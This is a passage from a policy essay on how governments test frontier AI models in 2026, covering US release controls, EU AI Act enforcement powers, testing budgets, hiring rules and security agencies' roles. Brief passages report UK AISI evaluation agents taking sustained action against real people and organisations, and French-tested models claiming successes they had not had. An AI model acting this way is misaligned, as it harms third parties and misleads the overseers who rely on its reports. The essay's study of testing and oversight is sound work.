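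OpenAI complied the next day. It gave around 20 companies a preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and shared their names with the government. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default" and described its cooperation as the best route to a wider release. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

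The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues, probably rightly, that OpenAI must have noticed what the government had just done to Anthropic. But a source told Axios that OpenAI was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic's models went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't be the whole explanation.

The administration launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The White House (2026) announced it as a system for collecting reports of software flaws, checking them and getting the most serious ones patched first. Three days later, a CNBC story, reposted as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), cited an unnamed person who expected the clearinghouse to put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could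 use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases and told CNBC that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

The published documents support the official's account of the law. The June order rules out licensing, and the announcement of the clearinghouse doesn't mention approving access to models. But the official's account is hard to reconcile with the events of June, when the government approved the organisations that could use Mythos 5 and asked OpenAI to limit its launch to approved partners. The White House clearly had influence over who received new models that summer, but the claim that every future release would need its approval rests on anonymous sources.

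### Why a host may not use its leverage

A host state also wants its companies to succeed, so it may protect them from scrutiny. Trump nearly didn't sign the June order. He had planned to sign it on 21 May, but the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) traces the cancellation to a call that morning from David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly said some in the industry feared that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement and let China take the lead. Trump said he didn't want to endanger America's lead.

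The draft was already mild, since it was voluntary and contained the same clause against licensing. Frazier and Rozenshtein discussed it as a 90-day review, whereas the order Trump signed twelve days later allows up to 30 days. The industry may therefore have got a shorter review out of the delay. But three weeks after the cancelled ceremony, the same government took Anthropic's newest models off the market. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls this approach volatile. Developers can't plan for such a government, and the government's own testers can't count on the access that a sudden intervention gives them.

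Using export controls also hurts the host. Kerry (2026) points out in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* that the administration had been trying to sell American AI to the world when it cut foreigners off. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to secure its own AI. Chinese competition increases the damage. In July, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones, Sacks blamed American restrictions and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." If a host often blocks its companies' exports, the companies it can scrutinize may eventually become less important.

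The people who can sign orders hold the leverage over developers, and they are rarely the people who test the models. In mid-2026, Lutnick and the White House held that leverage, while the testing centre in Lutnick's department, then called CAISI, remained small.

### The Brussels effect

A government that hosts no leading developer can still set conditions for selling to its citizens. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, used the term "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and a 2020 book to describe how companies come to follow EU rules in countries where the EU has no authority. Companies must meet European standards to sell in Europe, and if making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making a separate European version, they apply those standards everywhere. For example, when the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the law's main privacy rights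 to its customers worldwide.

Bradford gives five conditions for this to happen. The market must be too valuable to give up. The regulator must have the expertise and authority to enforce its rules, and those rules must be stricter than the rules elsewhere. They must apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers rather than investment capital. And the company's product or conduct must be hard to divide between markets.

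Frontier AI meets the last condition only in part. A developer trains one expensive model for the whole world, so a risk assessment written for the EU also covers the model that Americans use. Releases are much easier to divide by region, because a company can block European users and launch everywhere else. The EU can therefore expect more influence over how developers assess their models than over when they release them.

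The EU also had trouble with expertise at first. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 study by the Brussels think tank CFG, found that the EU AI Office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit more than 100 days after its launch. The Office was the only body in the new network of safety institutes with regulatory powers, yet some developers told CFG that they had chosen to work with UK AISI because it did the best work. This evidence is anecdotal, but it counts against the idea that companies respond only to leverage.

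### The AI Act's powers and fines

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, four main powers over companies that provide general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information (Article 91). If these don't show whether a company is complying, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92). It can also evaluate a model to investigate "systemic risks", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. It can ask a company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93). It can fine a company that refuses to comply with any of these measures or breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models (Article 101).

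Since 2 August 2025, these rules have required companies to test their most capable models and report serious incidents, among other duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows officials to ask for a model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and anything the company's employees can see. They can also make the company turn off logging of the officials' tests. In 2023, the companies refused to give British officials the weights and agreed to keep no logs only after negotiation.

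The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore fine a developer with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million. The €15 million figure is the higher limit only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory lose 15 per cent of a year's revenue.

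These are maximum fines, and they apply only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission must also send the company preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. A developer could probably stall for months, which is a long time when it may replace the model within the year.

Many companies agreed to cooperate before the Commission could fine them. In July 2025 the Commission published a Code of Practice, a voluntary set of detailed commitments that companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The leading Chinese developers weren't among the first signatories either.

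Meta still has to obey the Act but must prove its compliance another way, and the Commission has warned that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information. So the law gave companies a reason to sign even while fines were a year away. Several of the signatories also had another reason, since they had already made similar safety promises to other governments.

### What the Act gives before release

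The Commission's powers are strongest once a model is on sale in Europe. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no clear right to demand an unreleased model for testing.

The European Commission may hear about a model while the company is still training it, because the company has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, normally 10²⁵ calculations in training. Signatories of the EU's code of practice also promise a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time it goes on sale. Under *Article 92* of the Act, the EU AI Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the company about its own tests and safeguards before asking for access to the model.

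The Commission can go further and keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health. Under the July regulation, it must also have evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act. This power helps if a company has hidden a dangerous model or ignored its duties, but much less if the company has filed every document and only a skilled outside tester would find the danger.

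The Act may also affect a model before launch, because a developer has good reason to test it properly if officials can demand employee-level access the day after release. But European officials would still be examining a model that the public, including any attackers, could already use.

A developer can also delay its European launch or skip Europe. Google opened its Bard chatbot to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, after the Irish data protection regulator had asked for more information. The regulator got answers and some changes, so European leverage partly worked. Meta went further in 2024 and said it would not release its next image-capable models in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation.

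The developer with a turnover of €20 billion would have little reason to leave Europe for good. If a fifth of its sales were there, leaving would cost €4 billion a year, more than six times the maximum fine. Delaying a launch would cost far less, because European customers would keep paying for the older model. Losing 5 per cent of European revenue during a two-month delay would cost about €33 million. The real figures vary by company, and in a close race a delay could cost more in lost customers. But a developer that is unsure what European regulators will require can usually afford to launch elsewhere first, and European officials would then have to wait for a model that Americans were already using.

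## Money, pay and hiring rules

The European Commission can demand a model's weights from its developer, but it also needs people who know how to examine them. Money is the usual explanation for why some governments have such people and others don't, but this explanation combines two claims. One is that only rich states can afford to test frontier AI. The other is that many states have the money for testers but can't hire them, because their civil services pay too little or hire too slowly. The distinction matters because a finance minister can fix a shortage of money in one budget, while speeding up hiring may require changes to employment law.

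### What a testing team costs

The table compares five testing budgets with everything the same governments spend. It assumes that Singapore's money lasts five years and Australia's four.

| Government | Testing budget per year | Total spending per year | Testing budget per million spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | £66m | about £1.3 trillion | £50 |
| United States | $10m | about $7 trillion | $1.40 |
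| Canada | C$10m | about C$580bn | C$17 |
| Australia | A$7.5m | about A$780bn | A$10 |
| Singapore | S$10m | about S$124bn | S$80 |

The spending totals are rounded figures for 2025 or 2025–26. Britain's total covers the whole public sector, while the American, Canadian and Australian totals leave out state and provincial spending.

The United States comes last in government spending on testing, with about a thirty-fifth of Britain's share, so wealth does not decide how much governments spend. Singapore seems to come first, but its S$50 million pays for the whole university centre that hosts its institute. At Britain's rate, the American centre would get about $350 million a year. IFP's figure of $850 million must use a different measure of spending, but either sum is many times the centre's budget.

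These shares show what governments chose to spend. The cost of a useful team helps show what they could afford. Fifty technical staff would cost $17.5 million a year at IFP's estimate of $350,000 each. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that UK AISI had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. At that ratio, a technical team of 50 would also need about 90 non-technical staff. If each cost about £70,000 a year in salary and pension, as a strategy lead at UK AISI does, they would add roughly $8.5 million a year.

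Computing costs are harder to estimate. If they equal the cost of technical staff, the total is about $44 million. That is close to half of UK AISI's budget, with about half as many technical staff, so the estimate is at least plausible.

A $44 million team would take about 0.01 per cent of the Canadian federal government's annual spending, about 0.05 per cent of Singapore's, and 0.2 per cent of Estonia's roughly $20 billion. In Rwanda, where the government spends about $5 billion a year, it would take almost 1 per cent. Cost rules out a full team for the poorest states and makes one a hard choice for a small rich state, but it can't explain why Canada, Japan or Australia has no team of this size.

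Costs could rise a lot because long test runs on new models are expensive. If computing cost ten times as much, the total would be about $200 million. Estonia would then face about the same relative cost as Rwanda does now, while Canada would still spend only 0.05 per cent.

### Public pay and developers' pay

Governments that can afford testers still have to compete for them with the companies whose models they test. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) cites an average compensation cost of $106,920 per employee per month, or nearly $1.3 million a year, from the company's updated prospectus. The average covers all staff, not only researchers. Anthropic spends $44 million on its employees in less than three days.

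The UK AI Security Institute pays its technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to *Misuse Red Team*, its 2026 advertisement for researchers who attack models' safeguards. The top salary is about $195,000, less than the average employee costs Anthropic in two months.

Even £145,000 is far above normal civil service pay for such work. The institute adds a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to a base salary of £74,605. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97 per cent applies only to the base. Before it was renamed in early 2025, the AI Safety Institute advertised salaries of £105,000 to £135,000 for its fifth and sixth levels. The 2026 range for those levels is the same, so inflation has cut their real value.

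American testers earn about as much as British ones. NIST's *Supervisory IT Specialist (AI) Job* (2025) offered $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure was that year's legal ceiling on most federal salaries, although agencies can pay more for a limited number of critical posts. NIST's *Applied AI Technical Lead & Strategic Analyst (Information Technology Laboratory)* (2026), an April advertisement from another NIST laboratory, offered up to $187,093. Pay scales therefore can't explain why UK AISI has more than three times as many staff as the American centre, but the difference in their budgets can.

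The EU pays less at the lower levels. Transformer found that recent AI Office salaries ranged from $55,000 to $120,000, though EU staff pay little tax. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*, a contract agent with two years' experience would have taken home about €4,180 a month in 2024, and one with more than five years' about €4,670. Having two small children would have added another €1,500, about three times as much as the extra experience.

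The EU's problems went beyond low pay. In late 2024 the Office advertised for a lead scientific adviser to guide its testing of general-purpose models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) put the basic salary at €13,500 to €15,000 a month, about what UK AISI pays its best-paid technical staff, before counting the tax advantage. Applications closed on 13 December 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that the post was still vacant in May 2025, and Transformer found it vacant again that autumn, as was the post of head of the safety unit.

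### Who is allowed to hire whom, and how fast

British law has required open competition for civil service jobs since 2010. The same law lets the Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, make exceptions, as its head explained in a letter to government departments (Stuart, 2024). An exception must meet the needs of the Civil Service or help it take part in a government employment scheme, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

 

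Departments can make most exceptions to recruitment on merit themselves, but they need the Commission's approval to pay someone £97,000 or more, or to appoint them for over two years, as its then interim chief executive explained (Owen). *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI specialists as an example of people the civil service struggles to recruit. The top three of UK AISI's five technical pay levels are above £97,000, so the institute would have had to make a separate case to the Commission for each senior researcher.

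In 2024 the institute asked the Commission for a faster way to hire, because its candidates were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Commission created "Class Approvals", which let the institute fill a set number of posts without naming each person in advance. In return, the institute had to hold technical and behavioural interviews and report on its appointments. The Commission later raised the number of posts and offered the scheme to other bodies. This account comes from the Commission, which was describing its own success, and includes no figure for the time saved.

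The Civil Service Commission's public list, *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025), includes 15 appointments at the institute, all for 24 months. The appointees include research engineers, a head of alignment and a chief information security officer. The other 18 people on the list, from across government, were all secondees.

UK AISI can also recruit abroad. It opens technical jobs to almost all nationalities and offers to sponsor visas, according to its *Careers* page. But the common security clearances usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at the institute, told GovInsider that these rules can keep foreign experts from sharing what they know in classified settings.

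The American centre, CAISI, can also hire quickly. It has advertised jobs under "direct-hire authority", which lets an agency with a severe shortage of candidates skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans. NIST's January 2025 advertisement was open for six days. Successful applicants to CAISI must take a drug test and may have to serve a one-year trial, after which they lose the job unless the agency certifies that keeping them advances the public interest. These conditions might deter a researcher who has a secure offer from a developer.

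Europe's process is slower. In July 2026 the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) invited applications for about 40 enforcement jobs. Candidates had to be EU citizens, know two EU languages and register for a standard computer-based test, which they must pass before appointment. Applications closed on 8 September, but hiring is spread over 2027 and depends on that year's budget. An applicant could wait four to sixteen months to be hired, although the Commission has had its enforcement powers since August 2026.

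Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from technology, told Transformer that candidates had taken other jobs while they waited. Pressure to balance 27 nationalities slowed hiring further, although a staffing expert thought the balance was a political preference, not a written rule.

Singapore avoids civil service rules by housing its institute in a university, whose researchers are not civil servants. That should make it easier to hire foreigners and match academic pay. But the benefit is hard to measure because there is no firm public figure for the number of staff, and the institute has no confirmed access to models before release.

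### Why researchers accept less, and what it costs

A two-year contract makes low pay easier to accept. A researcher who wouldn't give up a developer's salary permanently may do so for two years, much as academics take fellowships. Secondees give up even less, because they keep their old jobs.

UK AISI also appeals to researchers because it offers freedom to publish, plenty of computing power and access to unreleased models from several competing companies, which no developer can offer its own staff. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with attracting top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector.

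Short contracts can leave a team spending much of its time training new staff. If everyone in a team of 50 left after two years, it would need 25 new people every year. If each took six months to learn the job, a quarter of the team's paid time would go on learning. Extensions reduce the problem, but they need further approval. UK AISI has no public turnover rate, though its careers page now describes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. EU contracts can last six years in total and American ones can be extended up to four, so the slower systems may do better on turnover.

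Testers who expect to leave also have to think about their next employer, which may be a company whose model they are testing. This could make them lenient, but it could equally make them thorough, since finding a serious flaw improves a security researcher's reputation. Neither effect has been measured. CAISI requires staff to disclose their financial interests every year, which would reveal whether they own shares in a developer but not whether they hope to work there.

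In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the science committee, objected to Matt Clifford's plan to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while working for Anthropic. She called it a "clear conflict of interest" and asked whether ministers thought any conflict too serious to manage by stepping back from particular decisions. Clifford was never a tester, but the same question applies to testers who join developers.

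### Did political backing produce the exemptions?

Flexible hiring could be just another result of having a powerful sponsor. UK AISI based its case to the Commission on an urgent strategic goal, and a prime minister's interest makes a goal look urgent. In the Commission's account, Jade Leung described the institute as one of the government's highest-priority programmes. The taskforce also recruited its first researchers in 2023, before Class Approvals existed.

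On the other hand, an independent regulator makes these decisions, and exceptions are common. The Civil Service Commission's *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025) reports that the commission considered 442 exceptions between January and November 2025, slightly fewer than a year earlier. The institute's 15 listed appointments came after Sunak had left office, but his successor also supported the institute, so the timing doesn't settle the matter.

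The bodies that later received Class Approvals are a better test of the hiring rules, since some of them probably have no sponsor in Downing Street. The rules matter if these bodies fill specialist posts about as quickly as UK AISI, but if they still struggle, UK AISI's success in hiring probably owes more to its political backing. The Commission could help by publishing hiring times before and after each approval, the share of candidates who accept offers, and the requests it refused.

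## Security and intelligence agencies as a source of expertise

Faster hiring rules help a new institute recruit researchers but don't get them security clearances, which codebreakers and nuclear weapons scientists already have. States with large security establishments may therefore have had a head start in AI testing years before anyone needed to do it.

There is a strong case for using security and intelligence agencies' expertise to test frontier AI. To find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon, a tester has to know how people make weapons, which steps they find hard and which of the model's answers are wrong. Governments keep much of this knowledge secret. Intelligence agencies also know which groups are trying to get such weapons. Their staff can run an unreleased model on computers with no internet connection, so there is less risk of a foreign spy copying it. Developers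 and other agencies have some reason to trust them, because they have handled secrets for decades. A new institute would need years to build all this itself, but it can borrow it from an existing agency.

### What Britain's agencies lent

GCHQ contributed people from the start, when its director sat on the 2023 taskforce's advisory board. In autumn 2025 Adam Beaumont, who had been GCHQ's chief AI officer, became interim director of UK AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that he had worked in government since 2007 and had led an AI research laboratory. UKTN (2026) reported that he returned to GCHQ in August 2026, when Henry de Zoete took over.

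GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gives more practical help. Software companies have long had ways to receive reports of security flaws, and the NCSC and UK AISI have studied how far these could work for flaws in AI safeguards. They have also jointly published work on how defenders can use frontier models. According to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), they have been working out since October 2026 how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

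UK AISI had already had its own incident during a cyber evaluation. It gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they took sustained action against real people and organisations. The institute disclosed this in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes made with NCSC support: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring of tests and a review of test design. The institute resumed most testing about two months later. Having a director from GCHQ had evidently not been enough to prevent the incident, but a new institute in a country without an NCSC would have had to find help with these changes elsewhere.

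According to public records, GCHQ contributed mostly people and advice. Nobody outside government can say how much secret knowledge about attackers went into the institute's tests. Many of the senior researchers who built the institute's technical team came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, not from GCHQ.

### How Washington divided the work

In October 2024, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that set out which American agency should test for what. The White House (2024) told the Commerce Department's AI centre, now called CAISI, to arrange voluntary tests of unreleased models and to be the developers' main contact if anyone found a serious danger. Other agencies would run the classified tests and share their results with the centre within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed.

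The National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether a model could speed up cyberattacks. Its AI Security Center, founded in 2023, was to run them. President Trump's order of June 2026 gave the NSA's director the final say on which models the voluntary scheme covers, and let the Commerce Department only consult on the design of the tests. The order doesn't oblige a developer to hand over an unreleased model, although Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that there is no opting out of the NSA's oversight. In August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" models (DiMolfetta, 2026).

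Tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters, far more than the Commerce Department's CAISI could afford to hire. But CAISI also tests frontier models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified facilities, with evaluators from other agencies. VandeHei (2026) therefore goes too far in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios story from 6 December, by calling the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to red-team the best models.

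CAISI borrows these experts through an interagency taskforce called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). Its members develop tests together and run joint red-teaming exercises on subjects from chemical weapons to critical infrastructure. Ten of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories joined when it started in November 2024, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026, according to NIST. Membership is a poor measure of effort, since an agency can send someone to meetings without testing anything. Still, CAISI needs the taskforce because it is too small to employ its own specialists in all these subjects.

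The energy laboratories contribute weapons scientists, large computers and buildings where people can discuss classified information. Biden's memorandum told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, to prepare automated tests and a system for expert red teaming. The agency was to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right level of classification. It would test the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after extra training that might bring out dangerous knowledge.

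### Why a civilian tester could not check for nuclear secrets

A civilian institute could not have done the NNSA's work with Anthropic by itself. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the American government treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government document. A civilian tester who asks a model how to build a nuclear bomb can't distinguish a workable design from a plausible mistake without classified knowledge. If the design is workable, the tester also has secret information on an ordinary computer.

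The NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in a secure system in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already on sale, and later moving on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

After a year of red teaming, the NNSA had to tell Anthropic what to look for without giving away secrets. It drew up a list of signs that distinguish work on weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept it at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a second AI system that flags worrying conversations. The company couldn't show officials its users' private conversations, so it generated hundreds of artificial ones from the agency's examples.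 The NNSA then checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly.

Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the dangerous prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the test prompts were dangerous, whereas almost none of the questions from real users are. If the test used 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 4 per cent even though the test found none. In real use, the classifier flagged some harmless conversations about news from the Middle East, which a second tool then cleared. It also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

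The NNSA couldn't have done this alone either, because it needed Anthropic's model and engineers. The two are also business partners. According to the company's announcement about its work with the Energy Department, Anthropic has supplied Claude to Lawrence Livermore, one of the agency's nuclear weapons laboratories, so the NNSA is testing a product that its own laboratory uses.

Governments need secret knowledge most when testing AI models for nuclear weapons risks. Much biological knowledge is published in journals, although Biden's memorandum also called for classified biological and chemical tests, with precautions so that nobody would mistake them for weapons development. In cybersecurity, UK AISI was able to publish its tests of Claude Mythos Preview within days, which would have been difficult if the tests had depended on secret techniques.

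### France's security institute

France put security officials in charge of its institute, INESIA, from the beginning. The prime minister's secretariat for defence and national security (SGDSN) steers it together with the economy ministry. INESIA has four members: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, which the SGDSN also oversees; Inria, a computing research institute; PEReN, a government unit that analyses digital platforms; and the national testing laboratory.

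INESIA published its first work on 7 December 2026, almost two years after the government created it (Boursorama, *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA*, 2026). ANSSI, Inria and PEReN had tested AI models on flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, and on a replica of a road tunnel. The models took control of the tunnel's fans but also reported successes they hadn't had (Boero, *L'ANSSI a confié un tunnel routier et le noyau Linux*, 2026), so an official who relied on their reports would have overestimated them.

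ANSSI has years of experience testing the security of computer systems, but this didn't fully prepare it to test AI. In August 2026 it was looking for a contractor to check its approach to future AI evaluations, according to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026).

### From "safety" to "security"

Politicians who dislike regulation may still fund protection against hackers and terrorists. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference. He argued that a government's main job is to keep its citizens safe. The institute would focus on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on bias or freedom of speech. It also got a criminal misuse team and closer links with the security agencies. According to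 UKAuthority, Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle may also have had a diplomatic reason. Three days earlier, US Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. UK AISI depended on American companies for its models and worked closely with American testers. Keeping a name that Washington disliked would have been an unnecessary risk, though ministers didn't give this as a reason.

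The American centre changed similarly in June 2025, when Howard Lutnick took "safety" out of its name. Trump had cancelled Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but the centre survived and kept its budget, and TRAINS gained members. The emphasis on security probably helped, because it gave an administration hostile to "safety" a reason to keep the testers.

A security mission doesn't protect every agency's budget. The Trump administration cut a third of the staff at CISA, the agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, and proposed cutting its budget by another $700 million, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute kept its funding and has since been promised more, but officials had committed to funding it until 2030 long before it took that name. In France, Emmanuel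 Macron devoted an entire defence council to AI in October 2026. But Loupia (2026) points out in *Emmanuel Macron place l’IA au rang du nucléaire et de l’espace* that the National Assembly had still not debated a cybersecurity bill that was nearly two years late under EU law.

Critics of the British change feared that the institute would ignore harms to ordinary people. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of AI, said it was disappointed. The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the technology industry, was more worried about military AI. It warned that "superficial scrutiny" in the name of security could let unsafe systems into use, and wanted evaluators kept separate from industry partnerships. *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director* (Hersey, 2025) described Beaumont's move from GCHQ as another step away from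 safety.

The AI Security Institute's later work only partly supports its critics. Since February 2025 it has studied whether chatbots misinform voters, how they change people's political opinions, why they flatter users and how much they help office workers. It has also worked on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which its founding paper had left out. It lists four posts on "human influence" since the change of name and one before, although it now publishes much more overall. Beaumont himself told The Star that AI's mimicry of human behaviour was a major fear. But none of the titles since the change is about discrimination. The Bletchley demonstration, in which a model gave less ambitious advice to working-class users, would be hard to fit into the new remit.

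"Security" has also come to include some of the concerns once called safety, though not bias and discrimination. In October 2026, British ministers said they would look at strengthening a cybersecurity bill to protect hospitals and utilities from AI systems that evade human control. Loss of control, one of the more speculative dangers in Sunak's 2023 speech, is now part of planning for cyber incidents.

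### Secrecy and its defenders

Secrecy is the most obvious drawback of relying on intelligence agencies. The NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part in the testing scheme. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the administration had agreed a testing framework with OpenAI, Anthropic and others but had not published it. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office raised reports that even the civilian centre had received orders to stop publishing its findings. Britain was less secretive, but UK AISI confirmed Beaumont's appointment only after a journalist asked about it.

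VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and sometimes delays them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He writes that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models and had asked companies to pause research that might help break encryption. He doesn't name his sources. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that two days later the NSA did not say whether it had made such a request. If VandeHei is right, the government has been using something close to the licensing power that Trump's order says it does not create, and outsiders can't judge whether the government has used that power well.

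Secrecy also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible. The Brennan Center notes that the June order puts three agencies jointly in charge of the classified tests without settling what happens if officials and a developer disagree when the 30 days run out. Congress had no part in designing the scheme. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it both protects American computers and breaks into foreign ones. It kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years so that it could exploit it. Its tool for doing so leaked, and in 2017 criminals used the tool in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Given that history, the NSA might prefer to keep some of the flaws that AI models find secret.

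Defenders can fairly reply that some tests have to be secret, since a published answer key for nuclear questions would help someone build a bomb. The list that the NNSA wrote for Anthropic is evidence that an agency can share useful findings without revealing the secrets behind them. IAPS, a Washington think tank, welcomed the June order because it begins to build institutions the government will need as models improve. These are good reasons to classify test questions and some results, but much weaker reasons to hide the names of participating companies or the terms of the framework.

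Britain avoids some of the problem because UK AISI sits in a civilian ministry and, though it gets help from GCHQ, publishes much of its work, including the embarrassing report on its own agents. France has a partial answer to the charge that security bodies neglect social harms. On the same day as INESIA's first results, ANSSI and the French privacy regulator, with Inria and PEReN, released a free tool for checking whether a model has memorised personal data (Lausson, 2026, *C'est quoi PANAME, ce nouvel outil français qui attaque les IA*). The tool is weaker evidence that a security agency would take an interest in, say, biased hiring software, because protecting personal data is already close to ANSSI's usual work.

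Security agencies can also make governments less willing to share with allies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that UK AISI lost access to new American models for 17 days in autumn 2026 because the White House wanted its own agencies to review them first. But Britain and the United States have shared signals intelligence since the Second World War, and their habits of cooperation may make it easier to share test results. Their testing bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities in July, though that model was Chinese, so neither government had to worry about giving away an American company's secrets.

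### Strong agencies with little AI testing

Israel looks like a counterexample. It has a highly regarded signals intelligence unit, a national cyber directorate and a large security industry, but little publicly known government testing of frontier AI. It was not among the ten founding members of the international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Some of its expertise is in private companies. Irregular, a company with Israeli founders, tests models for leading developers and has worked with UK AISI on how much computing power a cyber evaluation needs. Israel's agencies may be testing models in secret, so it is hard to tell whether the country is really a counterexample.

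Cleared staff and secret knowledge do not seem to be enough for a government to scrutinize frontier AI. If they were, Canada and Australia should be close behind Britain, because both share intelligence with the NSA and GCHQ through the Five Eyes alliance. Yet their AI institutes still have no confirmed pre-release access to models. France had a strong cybersecurity agency, but its institute took almost two years to publish its first work.

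These cases are good evidence that having security agencies isn't enough for a government to test AI. It also has to hire machine-learning researchers and persuade developers to hand over their models. Once it has done both, its security agencies can make the tests much better, and they may be indispensable for testing what a model knows about nuclear weapons. Japan has never built a nuclear weapon, so its institute would probably have to ask an ally to check a model's answers about warheads, however many researchers it hired.

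## Local pools of machine-learning researchers

Japan would first have to find machine-learning researchers, and most people look for work near home. Governments have more trouble than companies hiring from abroad because they require security clearances, offer short contracts and pay less. A researcher in London might accept lower pay for two years if the office is a short Underground ride away and Google DeepMind might hire her back afterwards. Few researchers would move their families from Toronto to London for the same pay and a two-year contract.

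If this is right, a government can test frontier AI only if enough machine-learning researchers already live nearby. Britain's main advantage in 2023 would then have been DeepMind, and Sunak's interest would have mattered much less.

### London and the San Francisco Bay Area

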